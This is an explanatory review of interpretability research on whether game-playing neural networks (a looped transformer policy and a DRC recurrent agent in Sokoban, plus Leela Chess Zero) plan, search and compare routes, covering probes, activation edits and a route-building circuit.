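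The Looped Actor's tendency to settle is weak evidence of planning because Rusch's group designed it to settle. Its scaling, which is the same as in Movahedi's network, keeps the state bounded and favors convergence without guaranteeing it. The simple rule ½*z* + *x* would pass the same stopping test. More than 95 percent of the runs stop before the sixteenth loop, which makes the policy over 60 percent faster than one that always runs all 16. The speedup is useful, but a policy that extracted features of the board and then stopped changing could produce it too.

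The number of loops is more informative, because the design doesn't fix how it varies from board to board. Rusch's group measured the difficulty of a Boxoban position by the number of pushes left in the quickest solution. In episodes the policy solved, the average number of loops rose almost without interruption from about 6 with one push left to more than 10 with 19 left. In episodes it failed, the number of loops had no meaningful relation to the remaining pushes.

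Solutions with eighteen more pushes take only slightly more than four extra loops. Value iteration needs one more sweep for each additional move, so the Looped Actor is not running value iteration at one move per loop. It could be working on several parts of a solution at once, since attention connects the whole board in each loop. It could also be using the later loops for something that only correlates with solution length.

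Confidence is one possible explanation for earlier stopping. The output layers give each action a score and convert the scores to probabilities. If two actions have equal scores and one gains a point, its probability rises from 50 to 73 percent, a divergence of 0.12. If it is already eight points ahead and gains another, the divergence is only 0.0001. The same change in scores therefore delays stopping when the policy is uncertain, but not when one action is far ahead. Near the end of a level, most boxes are on their targets and the next move is often obvious, so the policy would stop earlier there even if it never looked ahead.

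Rusch's training objective has no term that penalizes the policy for using more loops. A low loop count therefore shows only that the probabilities settled after a few loops, not that the policy has learned to save computation on easy positions.

The failed episodes are harder to interpret. If the policy failed because it ran out of time on difficult positions, those positions should have high counts. The absence of any relation suggests that the policy often settles early on a bad choice, as a network with wrong attractors would. But the solved and failed groups also contain different positions. Once a bad push has made a level unsolvable, there is no number of remaining pushes to plot, so the failed group presumably contains only positions from before that push. Comparing solved and failed attempts from the same starting positions would remove this difference.

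### What the theorem on adaptive computation proves

The theorem by Rusch's group on single-action tasks, mentioned earlier, also shows that a policy that varies how much it computes can need much less computation than one that doesn't. The theorem uses one task for each number *n*, each with two possible actions. The policy reads a string of *n* + 1 bits, and the first bit indicates whether the case is easy or hard. In easy cases, action 0 is always right. In hard cases, which are rare, the right action depends on a long calculation.

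An adaptive policy reads the first bit and does the calculation only if necessary. A policy with a fixed running time has to allow enough time for the hardest case and then spends it on every case. Both can earn the maximum reward, but for large *n* their average costs differ:

- The adaptive policy needs at most *cn* + 1 steps, where *c* is a constant.
- Any fixed-time policy of limited program length needs more than *n*² steps.

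If *c* were 5, the adaptive policy would need at most 5,001 steps for *n* = 1,000, and the fixed-time policy would need more than a million.

The proof constructs cases that no quick program can solve. Some of the bit strings contain the description of a program. To find the right action for such a string, run the program on the string for up to *n*² steps and, if it finishes, do the opposite of what it outputs. For every short enough program, some string contains that program's description. If the program finishes within *n*² steps on that string, its output is wrong. A fixed-time policy that always earns the reward must therefore take longer than *n*² steps on the string that describes it. Since it takes the same time on all strings of the same length, it must take that long on the others too.

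This shows that adaptive computation can save an unlimited amount of work in some tasks, but not that Sokoban is such a task, that training will find the adaptive policy, or that a small KL divergence is a good way to recognize an easy case. Rusch's group acknowledges that the Looped Actor's use of computation is not guaranteed to be optimal. The saving also does not depend on planning, since a policy can benefit from varying its computation whenever some inputs are harder than others.

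### Pacing before the first push

The DRC always runs three iterations per time step and has no stopping rule. It can get more iterations only by taking more time steps, and the standard game has no action for waiting. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that their agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box. Each move lowers the reward by 0.1 in their version of the game, so this looks wasteful. They propose that the agent is *pacing*, which gives its network time to plan before a push that it can't undo.

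Pacing for four moves reduces the agent's reward by about 0.4 and delays all later rewards, which the discount factor of 0.97 shrinks by 11 percent over that time. If the agent can expect a return of 8 after the extra twelve iterations, pacing is worthwhile only if it would otherwise expect less than about 6.7. By this rough calculation, it should pace mainly when it is at serious risk of spoiling the level.

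The researchers found 13,702 such cycles on the medium levels, most of which began in the first five time steps. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75 percent of the early cycles. In another experiment, they replaced a cycle of *N* moves with *N* thinking steps. In at least 60 percent of the levels, the agent then followed the same path as before for 30 steps or more. This suggests that in these cases the cycles matter mainly because they give the agent more time to compute.

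In a third experiment, the researchers trained new agents that could choose to stand still for a penalty of between 0.05 and 0.1, while the penalty for moving remained 0.1. The lower the penalty for standing still, the more often the agents did it. The total number of steps they spent on cycles and standing still stayed roughly constant or fell slightly, so some of the cycles were a substitute for waiting. The agents with the lowest penalty for standing still also solved fewer levels, 60 percent compared with 70 percent, so the change affected more than how they spent their pauses.

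The group also decoded the agent's plans during the cycles, using a probe that predicts where boxes will move (described in the next section). They scored each decoded plan by F1, which is 100 percent if the probe finds all the future box moves and predicts no others. They compared each step in a cycle with a step outside a cycle at the same point in another episode.

| On hard levels | In cycles | Outside cycles |
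|---|---|---|
| F1 score at the start (percent) | 51.1 | 68.1 |
| Gain in F1 per step (percentage points) | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Growth of the plan per step (squares) | 2.03 | 1.37 |

The decoded plans are worse when a cycle begins, and they then improve 60 percent faster than outside cycles. The poor starting plans support the group's explanation well, since an agent that needs time should pace when its plan is poor. The faster improvement is weaker support, because a poor plan has more room to improve, and the plans close almost the same share of the remaining gap in both cases. At the start of a cycle, the score is 48.9 points short of perfect, and a gain of 0.96 points closes 2.0 percent of that gap. Outside cycles, the gap is 31.9 points, and the smaller gain there closes 1.9 percent of it.

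The growth in length has a similar problem. A push drops out of the plan once the agent makes it. The agent pushes boxes outside cycles but not during them, so plans would grow faster during cycles even if the network added squares at the same speed.

It is also unclear whether the agent pauses on purpose. Taufeeque's group calls most of the cycles deliberate, meaning that training rewarded them. A simpler possibility is that the agent wanders back and forth because its preferred direction keeps changing while the plan is unfinished. In one test level with two equally good routes, it walked three steps to the right, came back, and went left. The network also doesn't seem to have a clear internal signal for pacing. A probe that the group trained to detect whether the agent was in a cycle reached an F1 score of only 31 percent, compared with 12.8 percent for always answering yes.

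The agents that could stand still provide the best evidence against mere wandering. Indecision between left and right explains why an agent walks in both directions, but not why it would choose to stay where it is. Together with the replacement experiments, this makes it likely that many of the cycles exist because they give the network time to compute. But when any agent learns to delay through reward, the fact that the extra time helps doesn't show what the network does with it.

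### Effort and difficulty

Both the Looped Actor and the DRC tend to use more computation when a solution is far away or a plan is poor. Whether this indicates planning depends partly on how difficulty is defined. The length of a solution doesn't determine how hard it is to find, because that also depends on how many plausible alternatives there are. A long solution can be easy to find if there is only one sensible way to continue.

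The comparison with A\* separates these two kinds of difficulty. A\* keeps a list of positions it could examine next and picks the one with the lowest estimated total cost. Taufeeque and colleagues estimated the remaining cost by adding up each box's distance to its nearest target, ignoring walls and other boxes. The number of positions A\* examines measures how many false leads it followed. The number of thinking steps a level needed correlated with the length of its solution but not with the number of positions A\* examined, apart from a weak correlation at the upper end of the range.

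The missing correlation is little evidence about search in general, because the number of positions searched depends heavily on the cost estimate. This version of A\* uses an estimate that is badly wrong when each box belongs on a distant target, but a search that better recognizes fatal pushes might solve the same level easily.

Other networks adjust their computation to difficulty in tasks that involve no planning. Movahedi and colleagues trained a network to work out the combined result of a sequence of rearrangements of five objects. After training on sequences of up to 32 rearrangements, it still reached 98 percent accuracy on sequences of 128, and the number of loops grew smoothly with sequence length. The task doesn't require choosing an action or predicting its consequences, and longer sequences take more loops because there is more to calculate.

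Effort that rises with difficulty is neither specific to planning nor necessary for it. Value iteration with a fixed number of sweeps does the same work on every level, and a program that searches for one second per move takes the full second even when the best move is obvious.

It would be stronger evidence of planning if the amount of computation depended specifically on the consequences of a move. Researchers could test this in the Looped Actor by pairing the two-box level with one that looks almost the same but has a second route to the far target, which makes the downward push harmless. They would need many such pairs, matched for the number of remaining pushes and for how confident the policy is after its first loop. If the policy regularly took more loops where the obvious push is fatal, the extra computation would depend on what the push leads to. The policy could still be reacting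 to a visual warning sign it had learned, so researchers would also have to examine what the network represents during those loops.

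## Whether the internal states contain a plan that guides action

Before choosing an action, a policy may compute a whole route or only the next move. Its action preferences do not show which, because they concern only the current time step. Researchers therefore use the probes and edits mentioned earlier to look for representations of future moves in the network's internal state.

### How a probe decodes future moves

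Bush and colleagues decoded plans from their DRC(3,3) as follows.

1. They let the trained agent play 3,000 levels and recorded each episode to its end.
2. They labelled every square at every time step by what happened there later. The *box label* is the direction in which the agent next pushes a box off the square. The *agent label* is the direction in which the agent next moves onto it. If this never happens again in the episode, the label is "never".
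3. They trained a linear probe to predict the label from *g*, the 32 numbers that one module stores for the square. The probe computes a score *w*ₖ · *g* for each class *k* and picks the class with the highest score. Five classes with 32 weights each make 160 weights, which the probe reuses for every square.
4. They tested the probe on 1,000 episodes from other levels.

The labels record what the agent does, whether or not it is correct. Suppose an agent finds the solution to the two-box level shown earlier. At the start, the box label is "right" on the lower box's square and on the near target, and "down" on the upper box's square. If the agent makes the greedy push instead, the only label is "down" on the upper box's square, because no box moves afterwards. The starting board is the same in both cases, so predicting the labels requires some information about how this agent will play.

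Most squares have the label "never", which makes accuracy a poor measure. If 90 of 100 squares are "never", a probe that always gives this answer is 90 percent accurate without having learned anything. Bush and colleagues therefore use the macro F1 score. For each class, the precision *P* is the share of the probe's predictions of that class that are correct, and the recall *R* is the share of that class's squares that the probe finds. Then

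F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

and macro F1 is the plain average over the five classes. The probe that always answers "never" gets 0.95 for that class and 0 for the four directions, so its macro F1 is only 0.19.

A high score could also mean that the labels are easy to guess from the board. As a control, Bush's group trained the same kind of probe on the board itself, without the network. They also compared probes that read one square with probes that read a patch of 3×3 squares. Averaging the class scores they published gives these macro F1 scores:

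| What the probe reads | Agent labels | Box labels |
|---|---|---|
| One square of the board | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 3×3 squares of the board | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| One square of the third module's memory | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 3×3 squares of the third module's memory | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The network's memory contains far more information about future moves than the nearby part of the board does. Most of this information can be read from the memory at the square it concerns, since also reading the neighbouring squares adds little. The comparison with the board is a rather weak control, though, because a probe on one square of the board receives only whether that square holds a wall, a box, a target or the agent, while the memory at that square has collected information from the entire board. A DRC with untrained weights would be a stronger control, because its memory also mixes information from many squares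 but contains nothing learned.

The DRC seems to store its plan as something more like a map with arrows on it than a list of moves. Bush and colleagues trained larger probes, which read a module's entire memory, to predict the agent's action one to ten time steps ahead. These did only slightly better than probes that read the whole board. A map like this fits the definition of a causally represented plan given earlier, in which the predicted action depends on the situation the agent will be in. But the map is incomplete. In the two-box level, the agent crosses the middle of the top passage twice, first to the left and later to the right, and the label records only the first crossing.

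### Plans that change over iterations and over training

To see how the plan develops, Bush and colleagues gave the agent five thinking steps at the start of 1,000 episodes and decoded the plan after each of the 15 extra iterations. Macro F1 rose over these iterations for both kinds of label in all three modules. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same rise in their own DRC, where the decoded routes also grew longer. Both changes occurred even within the three iterations of a single time step.

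Macro F1 measures how well the decoded plan matches what the agent goes on to do, so a rising score may not mean that the plan is getting better. Even if the internal state drifted at random, a late state would predict the agent's behavior better than an early one, because less drift would follow. The rising success rate during thinking steps makes it more likely that the plan does improve. As with readouts, the information may also be present early on in a form the probe can't read, because the probe was trained on states from the end of a time step, mostly in the middle of an episode.

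The ability to use thinking time develops alongside decodable plans during training. Bush's group saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million training steps. They trained new probes for each copy because the labels depend on how that copy plays. They also counted how many of 1,000 medium levels each copy could solve only with five thinking steps. Copies with more decodable plans solved more additional levels when given those steps.

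This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. Most of a network's abilities improve early in training, so two can grow together without one depending on the other. The count also leaves out levels that a copy solved without thinking steps but failed with them. The copies whose decoded plans improved most between the first and fifteenth iterations also tended to gain the most levels, which bears more directly on the proposed mechanism.

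But plans can become more accurate without helping the agent solve many more levels. Bush and colleagues also trained a DRC(1,9), which has a single module. Its decoded plans improved over five thinking steps (45 extra iterations), but those steps let it solve only an additional 0.8 percent of medium levels, compared with 5.3 percent for a DRC(9,1).

### What the Looped Actor's state reveals about the solution

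The DRC probes predict what the agent will do. Rusch and colleagues instead measured how much of the shortest solution they could decode from the Looped Actor. They took 50,000 Boxoban levels that the policy had not trained on and computed shortest solutions with a solver. A probe then predicted the box and direction of a later push, such as the fourth, from the policy's internal state after a given loop. With four boxes and four directions, a random guess is right 6.25 percent of the time.

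The probe's accuracy at predicting the next push rose from 50 percent after one loop to 75 percent after sixteen. Its accuracy rose from 30 to 45 percent for the fourth push, but only from 27 to 30 percent for the sixteenth. As a control, a probe that read only the encoded board, before any loop, predicted the next push with 27 percent accuracy and the sixteenth with 16 percent. In a second control, choosing randomly among pushes that wouldn't run into anything predicted the next push correctly 42 percent of the time.

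After one loop, the probe is only eight percentage points better than someone who knows which pushes are possible, and the later loops add much more. For the sixteenth push, however, the probe has almost all of its advantage over the encoded board after the first loop. Rusch's group interpret the results as local decisions getting sharper while the policy builds a coarse representation of a long plan. The evidence for sharper local decisions is good, but the evidence for a long plan is weaker, because once the state describes the board well, a probe may guess a distant push from regularities, such as which boxes usually have to be left until late in a level.

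The labels are also less suitable for finding a plan. If the policy follows a workable route that isn't the shortest, the probe's score counts that route as an error. The state may also make the best push easy to infer even when the policy is about to do something else. Researchers could avoid this by using the agent's own later pushes as labels and looking only at levels where these differ from the solver's.

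A probe could also work out part of the solution itself. This objection has some force here because the probe uses attention to combine all 101 tokens of the Looped Actor's state. The same kind of probe did poorly when it read the encoded board, which suggests that it can't calculate much from scratch. But the loops may produce useful intermediate results, such as which squares the agent can reach and which boxes are stuck, and the probe may finish the calculation.

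The objection is much weaker for the DRC, because a probe that computes five weighted sums from the 32 numbers at one square cannot trace a route across the board. If the probe correctly predicts that a box will leave the square to the right, the network must have computed most of what that prediction requires.

### Editing the state

Even a probe that perfectly predicted later actions from the agent's internal state would not show that the agent uses the information the probe extracts. A state can predict a later action because both depend on the same feature of the board. Suppose a policy follows the rule "never fill the near end of a dead-end passage first", and its network marks dead ends. A probe could use those marks to predict which box the agent will push last, even if the network does not represent that push.

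A network may not use all the information that probes can decode from it, and Bush and colleagues found an example in their DRC(9,1). Probes for box movement were slightly more accurate in the eighth module than in the sixth, but edits meant to change a box's route worked much better in the sixth. The researchers suspect that several modules represent the route but only the sixth changes it.

The vectors that a probe learns also tell researchers how to edit the state. To make the network represent class *k* at a square, Bush and colleagues add the vector for that class to the state at the square:

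*g′* = *g* + *w*ₖ

Taufeeque and colleagues look for the smallest change that brings the score up to a chosen target α. If *h* is the state and *p* the probe's vector for the desired class, the solution is

*h′* = *h* + ( *p* / ‖*p*‖² ) · max(0, α − *h* · *p*)

Here ‖*p*‖² is the squared length of *p*. For example, suppose the state is *h* = (2, −1) and the vector for "up" is *p* = (3, 4). The score for "up" is then 3 × 2 + 4 × (−1) = 2.

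- Adding the vector gives (5, 3), with a score of 27. This edit always raises the score by ‖*p*‖² = 25 and moves the state by a distance of 5.
- If the target is 12, the smallest edit gives (3.2, 0.6), which has a score of exactly 12. The state moves by a distance of only 2. If the score had been above 12 already, the formula would have left the state alone.

Raising the score for "up" isn't always enough to make it the highest. If the vector for "left" is (4, 3), "left" scores 29 after the first edit and 14.6 after the second, higher than "up" both times. Taufeeque's group therefore also set the scores of the other classes to zero. In the example, only the state (−5.1, 6.9) gives 12 for "up" and 0 for "left", and reaching it requires a move of 10.6. A real state has many more numbers, so such an edit doesn't have to be this disruptive.

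In either method, an edit that is too weak has no effect, and one that is too strong pushes the state so far from anything in training that the agent may act at random.

### Steering the DRC onto a longer route

Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long route to the same result. In one type of level, the agent walks along either route to reach the part of the board with the boxes and targets. In the other, it pushes one of the boxes along either route to a target. Without edits, the agent always takes the short route. The researchers added the "never" vector to the squares along the short route at every time step. They also put an arrow at the start of the long route until the agent had made its first step or push along it. An edit counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

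The table gives the success rates in percent, averaged over five probes. For comparison, the researchers repeated the edits with vectors of similar length from untrained probes.

| Edited module | Agent's path: trained | Agent's path: random | Box's route: trained | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

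Random vectors often changed the agent's path too, though results varied greatly from one set to the next. Perhaps almost any disturbance along the short path can send the agent the other way. The trained vectors still did far better, most clearly for box routes in the third module. The 200 levels of each type came from only 25 designs, which the researchers rotated and reflected.

The edits also changed the plan on squares that the researchers had not touched. In the examples they show, they placed only one arrow on the long route, and a probe then decoded the rest of it. The network thus appears to extend a route when given its beginning. When the researchers left out the "never" vectors, the edits worked less well, especially for the agent's path.

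Another set of 200 levels provides stronger evidence that later steps affect present choices. These levels contain the same trap as the two-box level, with one box and target at the entrance to a corridor and a second box and target at the far end. The agent solves most of these levels when given thinking steps, but without them it makes the greedy push and fails every level.

Bush's group tried to produce the same improvement without extra time. In one version of the experiment, they edited only the entrance square, adding an arrow for the agent's later step into the corridor. When they did this in the second module, the agent solved many of the levels, pushing the first box out of the way instead of onto the target. The arrow represented a later step but changed an earlier push, so it is hard to explain as a direct command. The network may just apply a learned rule that squares on the agent's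 route must stay free of boxes, but the earlier push would still depend on a represented future step.

Directly editing the box's route worked well in the third module, but in the second it worked no better than using random vectors. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between planned moves in or just after the second module and updates box routes in the third.

### Weaker effects on hard levels

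Taufeeque and colleagues tested their DRC(3,3) on the hard Boxoban levels instead of levels made for the purpose. They left out the first five time steps of each episode, when the plan is still forming, and let each probe read all three modules at a square. The box probe reached an F1 score of 86.4 percent and the agent probe 72.3 percent. They report that the box probe predicted at least 90 percent of box moves 50 steps before they happened. The 90 percent figure appears to be a share of the moves that occurred, so it would not count predicted moves that never happened.

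They then edited the state at the current square of the box or agent and recorded how often the action changed to match. The average covers about 24,000 edits. For the best case, they tried all three alternative directions in each situation and counted a success if any worked.

| What the edit changes | Average (percent) | Best case (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of a box | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Direction of the agent | 7.1 | 20.7 |
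| Which box comes next | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Which target comes next | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The group introduced the best case because the network seemed to resist certain edits. For example, it would not push a box against a wall if the box later had to come away from it. The best-case figures don't establish this explanation, because three attempts give more chances of success than one. If each attempt succeeded independently with a probability of 49.3 percent, at least one of the three would succeed 87 percent of the time, slightly more than the observed 82.5 percent. The same calculation for the agent's direction gives 19.8 percent, close to the observed 20.7. A better test would compare how often edits succeed when they lead to a stuck box and when they don't.

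The experiment that produced the 7.1 percent for the agent's direction differs in several ways from the one in which Bush and colleagues achieved 98.8 percent in the third module, so the two results may not contradict each other.

The levels probably matter most. In Bush's levels, both of the agent's paths lead to the same boxes, so the agent can take the long one without changing its plan for the boxes. On a hard level, a step in another direction often conflicts with the next push. Taufeeque and colleagues found support for this in their own simple levels. With one box and two equally good paths to it, edits to the agent's direction steered it reliably. In levels with more routes, these edits had less influence, and edits to the box directions worked better. They conclude that box directions take priority in the network and agent directions serve as secondary guidance.

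Taufeeque's group also made less extensive edits. They changed only the current square, so the rest of the state still contained the old plan, whereas Bush and colleagues changed every square of the short route at every time step. When Taufeeque's group stopped editing, the agent usually returned to a better route. It may have detected that the new plan was bad, or it may have followed what was left of the old one.

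Bush's scoring also required the agent to complete the level by the long way, whereas Taufeeque's required only that it take the intended action. The second criterion is easier to meet but is weaker evidence of long plans, since a network that stored only the next move could also satisfy it. The probes' labels differed too, with Taufeeque's agent probe predicting the direction in which the agent leaves a square and Bush's the direction in which it enters. Bush and colleagues found the leaving direction moderately harder to decode in their own network.

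Together, the experiments are good evidence that the DRC's box arrows guide its actions, including on difficult levels. The agent arrows seem to matter mainly where the plan for the boxes doesn't determine the agent's path.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Researchers can also intervene without first training a probe. In 2024, Jenner and colleagues intervened this way on the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a chess program. They used puzzles with a forced winning line to test whether the solver's second move influences the network's choice of the first.

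Their main method was activation patching. They altered a puzzle slightly so that the winning line no longer worked, and ran the network on both versions. They then copied the internal state of a single square, at a single layer, from the altered run into the original one. If the correct move lost much of its probability, the state of that square contained something the decision depended on. In the middle layers, the destination square of the solver's second move was unusually important, although no piece would arrive there until later.

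They also cut attention connections between the destinations of the solver's first two moves, as Sandmann and colleagues later did in their forgotten puzzles. This reduced the probability of the correct move much more than other cuts did. A probe could decode the solver's second move from the network's state before the first move.

The state copied in patching comes from a real run on a similar position, so it is less artificial than a state with an added vector. The results show that information connected with a later move affects the present one, but not that the network predicts the positions in between. It could have learned a tactical pattern that links the squares of the two moves, such as a sacrifice that works whenever a rook can reach a certain file. Bush and colleagues also note that the study found look-ahead but did not investigate a wider ability to plan.

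### A plan or a forecast

Training may lead a network to represent its future moves even if those representations don't guide its actions. The DRC's value estimate depends on what the agent will do next. If the agent is about to make the level unsolvable, an accurate estimate has to be low. Training can therefore reward the network for predicting its own habitual moves, which it can do without planning them.

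Editing the arrows can help distinguish this kind of forecast from a plan. If the arrows were used only to estimate value, changing them would change the estimate but not the actions. In the DRC, changing them also changed the actions. Some of the arrows may still be only forecasts, especially those for the agent's own path, because editing those had so little effect on hard levels.

Bush and colleagues also showed the DRC boards with boxes and targets but no agent. The network still formed routes from the boxes to the targets, with no behavior to predict. It may have processed these boards like ordinary ones, but the result suggests that it can form box routes without information about the agent's location.

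Networks without repeated computation can also contain decodable plans. Taufeeque and colleagues trained an ordinary deep network without memory or repeated layers, and a box probe for it reached an F1 score of 84.5 percent on medium levels. The decoded plans improved from the early to the middle layers, but their quality changed little from one time step to the next. Bush's group found decodable plans in another such network with 24 blocks, and their edits to the first block were very successful. Finding a decodable plan in a network with repeated computation therefore doesn't show that the network needs the repetition to plan. In the smaller DRC(1,1), the box probe predicted the next few pushes well and distant ones less well, so limited computation may mean a shorter plan.

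A route that guides action could still come from habit if the network recognizes a familiar arrangement of walls and recalls the route that usually works there. Such a route would pass the editing test, but recalling it would not count as planning for Bush and colleagues, who also require evaluation.

The network can change a route after forming it. When a new wall appeared across a decoded route in the middle of an episode, the route changed to go around it. When removing a wall opened a shorter way, the decoded route changed in only some levels. Walls never move in training, so the network cannot have learned a specific response to these changes. It could still have filled in a familiar route for the new board without comparing it with others. Only examining how the network builds and discards routes can show whether it compared them.

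## Whether alternative plans are compared

Search, as defined earlier, means choosing among several plans by their predicted value. A network that only repairs the failing parts of a single route is not searching. The decoded route may change from bad to good in either case, so the change alone cannot show which process produced it.

Search has four parts, and each needs its own evidence.

| Part of search | What would show it | What could be mistaken for it |
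|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | Two incompatible routes for the same box, present in the same iteration | One route that replaces another, or routes for two different boxes |
| Predicted consequences | A representation of where a push leads, which changes correctly when researchers change the board | A learned warning sign, such as a box above a dead end |
| Worth | A quantity for each route that rises and falls with how good its outcome is | A single value estimate for the whole position |
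| Selection | A different choice when researchers alter that quantity and nothing else | A preference for whichever route formed first |

### Routes that grow from both ends

Bush and colleagues think their DRC searches. They decoded its box routes after successive iterations and time steps, in levels they had built to make the routes easy to see. Some routes grew from a box towards a target, while others grew backward from a target until they met a box or a route coming from one. At one square per iteration, building a twelve-square route from both ends takes six iterations instead of twelve. The network also extended several routes in the same iteration. Bush and colleagues call this process parallelized bidirectional search.

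The routes that grow in parallel in these examples mostly belong to different boxes, so they are parts of one plan rather than alternatives. The examples relevant to comparison are those in which a route disappears. In one level, the decoded plan first sends a box down through a corridor to the nearest target. This would fail because the box would block the corridor, and the agent could no longer get behind it or reach another box further in. Over the next iterations, a longer route that avoids the corridor replaces the first one. In another level, the plan sends two boxes to the same target for three iterations. One box can't reach any other target, and by the fifth iteration the plan sends the other box elsewhere.

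This evidence consists of five selected examples for each pattern, and Bush's group describes it as qualitative. The pictures show that a route changed but not why. A refiner that overwrites its only route would produce the same pictures.

One of their tests does provide numbers. It uses levels with the corridor trap described earlier, with corridors 2, 6, 10 or 14 squares long. To solve at least half of the levels at each length, the agent needed zero, one, two and three thinking steps, respectively. Every four additional squares therefore required about one more thinking step, or three iterations. Information about the board can travel three squares per iteration, so the delay seems too long for the network to be only finding out which squares connect. Decoded plans from the longest corridors show a path growing back from the far end, and the agent's first push changes when the path reaches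 the entrance. This is good evidence that the network builds a route piece by piece before deciding. But building a single route this way would cause the same delay, so the test doesn't show that the network compares alternative plans.

The experiments with disappearing walls, described in the previous section, are weak evidence against the idea that the network continually compares plans. When a shorter route opened, the network often kept to its old one. Bush and colleagues suggest that it may treat some routes as complete and stop working on them.

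### Why one group found no search

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for the parts of search in their own DRC(3,3) and found no sign of two plans present at once and no mechanism for choosing between plans. They also failed to train a probe to decode a value for each plan, and the comparison with A\* gave no support for search. The network did seem to consider some routes one after another. In one level, their probe first predicted that a box would go down and right, and later predicted a different route, which the agent took.

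They were right to express low confidence in their conclusion, because a probe that fails to find a value shows only that the value isn't there in a form the probe can read. If the network stored a route and its value in the same numbers, for instance, there would be no separate value to find. The two groups trained their networks separately, so the networks could differ, but the routes the groups decoded behave much alike. The groups disagree mostly about whether a replaced route is enough evidence that the network evaluates routes. To settle this, researchers had to find the weights that build and remove routes.

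### The circuit that builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, did much of this work on the network from 2024. The network's three modules each store 32 numbers per square, giving 96 maps of the board, called channels. The researchers inspected every channel by hand and found that many can be read without a probe. In a "box right" channel, for example, a strong value on a square means a box on that square will be pushed to the right. They classified 59 of the 96 as *path channels*, which hold the routes of the boxes and the agent.

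To check the classification, the researchers erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous time step, and the share of medium levels solved fell by 57.6 percent. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 percent, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3 percent.

Some path channels cover roughly the next ten time steps, and others cover pushes ten to fifty steps away. A square can therefore hold plans for two different times. If one box will cross the square to the right and another will later cross it downward, the second push is stored in a long-term channel and moves to a short-term one after the first is over.

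The network builds its routes with *kernels*, small grids of weights that a convolution applies identically at every square. The process has five parts, which overlap in time.

1. **Starting.** Kernels that read the board place the first arrows next to boxes, targets and the agent.
2. **Extending.** Other kernels copy an arrow to the next square. Forward kernels continue a route from a box, and backward kernels continue it from a target. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so routes turn mainly where they can't continue.
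3. **Stopping.** Walls and targets contribute negative values, which cancel the arrows that would otherwise spill over them.
4. **Pruning.** The extension kernels also carry negative values along a route. A route that ends at a wall therefore weakens from that end back towards its beginning.
5. **Selecting.** Short-term arrows for different directions on the same square inhibit each other, and the strongest one switches the others off. The paper calls this a winner-takes-all mechanism. Long-term channels don't take part, so plans for later survive.

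A small level shows how the parts work together. The numbers and the rules are invented and much simpler than the network's.

```
#####
#@ ##
# $ #
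## ##
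## ##
##.##
#####
```

The box has to go down three squares to reach the target. A push to the right would put it in an alcove, and the agent could never get it out. The box's square is *a*, the alcove is *b*, and the two squares between the box and the target are *c* and *d*.

At the start, the box's square has a right arrow of 1.0 and a down arrow of 0.5. The target adds 0.4 to the down arrow on *d*, because pushing the box down from there fills the target. The wall beyond the alcove has a value of −1.0 for pushes to the right. In each round, every signal moves one square and is added to the arrow there for the same push direction. Signals from the box travel forward, while signals from the target and the wall travel backward.

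| Round | Right on *a* | Right on *b* | Down on *a* | Down on *c* | Down on *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 − 1.0 = 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.0 − 1.0 = 0 | 0 | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 |

In round 1, the wall stops the right-hand route at the alcove, but the right arrow on the box's square is still twice as strong as the down arrow, so an agent that acted at this point would ruin the level. In round 2, the wall's signal reaches the box and cancels the right arrow, while the target's signal strengthens the down arrow. If each arrow then reduces the other by its own strength, only the down arrow is left. Without the wall's signal, the right arrow would still have been stronger, at 1.0 compared with 0.9 for the down arrow.

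In the example, selection happens only at the end, but in the real network inhibition acts throughout. A route with a strong early lead could therefore suppress the better route before the evidence against the leading one arrives.

### How well the evidence supports the circuit

The researchers tested the pruning on a 20×20 level. A route growing backward from the target reached a junction and went straight instead of turning, because the weights for going straight are larger. It hit a wall, turned, and hit another. Negative values then travelled back along the route and weakened it at the junction. The side branch grew instead and met the route coming from the box. When the researchers changed the negative values at the second wall to positive ones, the decoded route went straight through the wall.

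They repeated this edit on cases, drawn from 512 levels, in which an arrow next to a square with a negative value had lost more than half its strength in one step. Making the negative value positive prevented the loss in 85.1 percent of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9 percent in the short-term ones. They think the second figure is lower because negative values have other uses in the short-term channels, including in the selection mechanism.

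To test the selection mechanism, the researchers built a level with two equally good routes, down then right or right then down. Both routes were active after the first iterations, but within two more time steps the slightly stronger one had switched the other off. When the researchers removed the weights between the two directions, both routes stayed active. Two routes active at once are the sign of simultaneous plans that the group had not found in 2024. Because the routes were equally good and a small built-in preference for "down" broke the tie, the test shows that the network selects one plan, but not that it selects the better one.

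The circuit also helps explain why the DRC failed zigzag levels from 16×16 on, however much extra computation it was given. Arrows weaken as a route gets longer, and on large boards they fade before the two ends meet. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update and maintain the network's state by 1.2, which let it solve zigzag levels up to 25×25. A larger increase could leave it stuck on a wrong route. A repair like this one is convincing evidence for the account of the mechanism that led to it.

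Four more networks the group trained from different random starts have similar path channels and extension kernels, and most have the same pattern of inhibition. In the original network, this pattern appeared after 19 million training steps, less than 1 percent of the total and well within the period when most of the benefit from thinking steps emerged.

The account does not yet explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes which plan the network selects. These gaps matter for the decisions that make Sokoban difficult, such as those in the two-box level, where the trap depends on how one box affects access to another.

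### Is this a world model?

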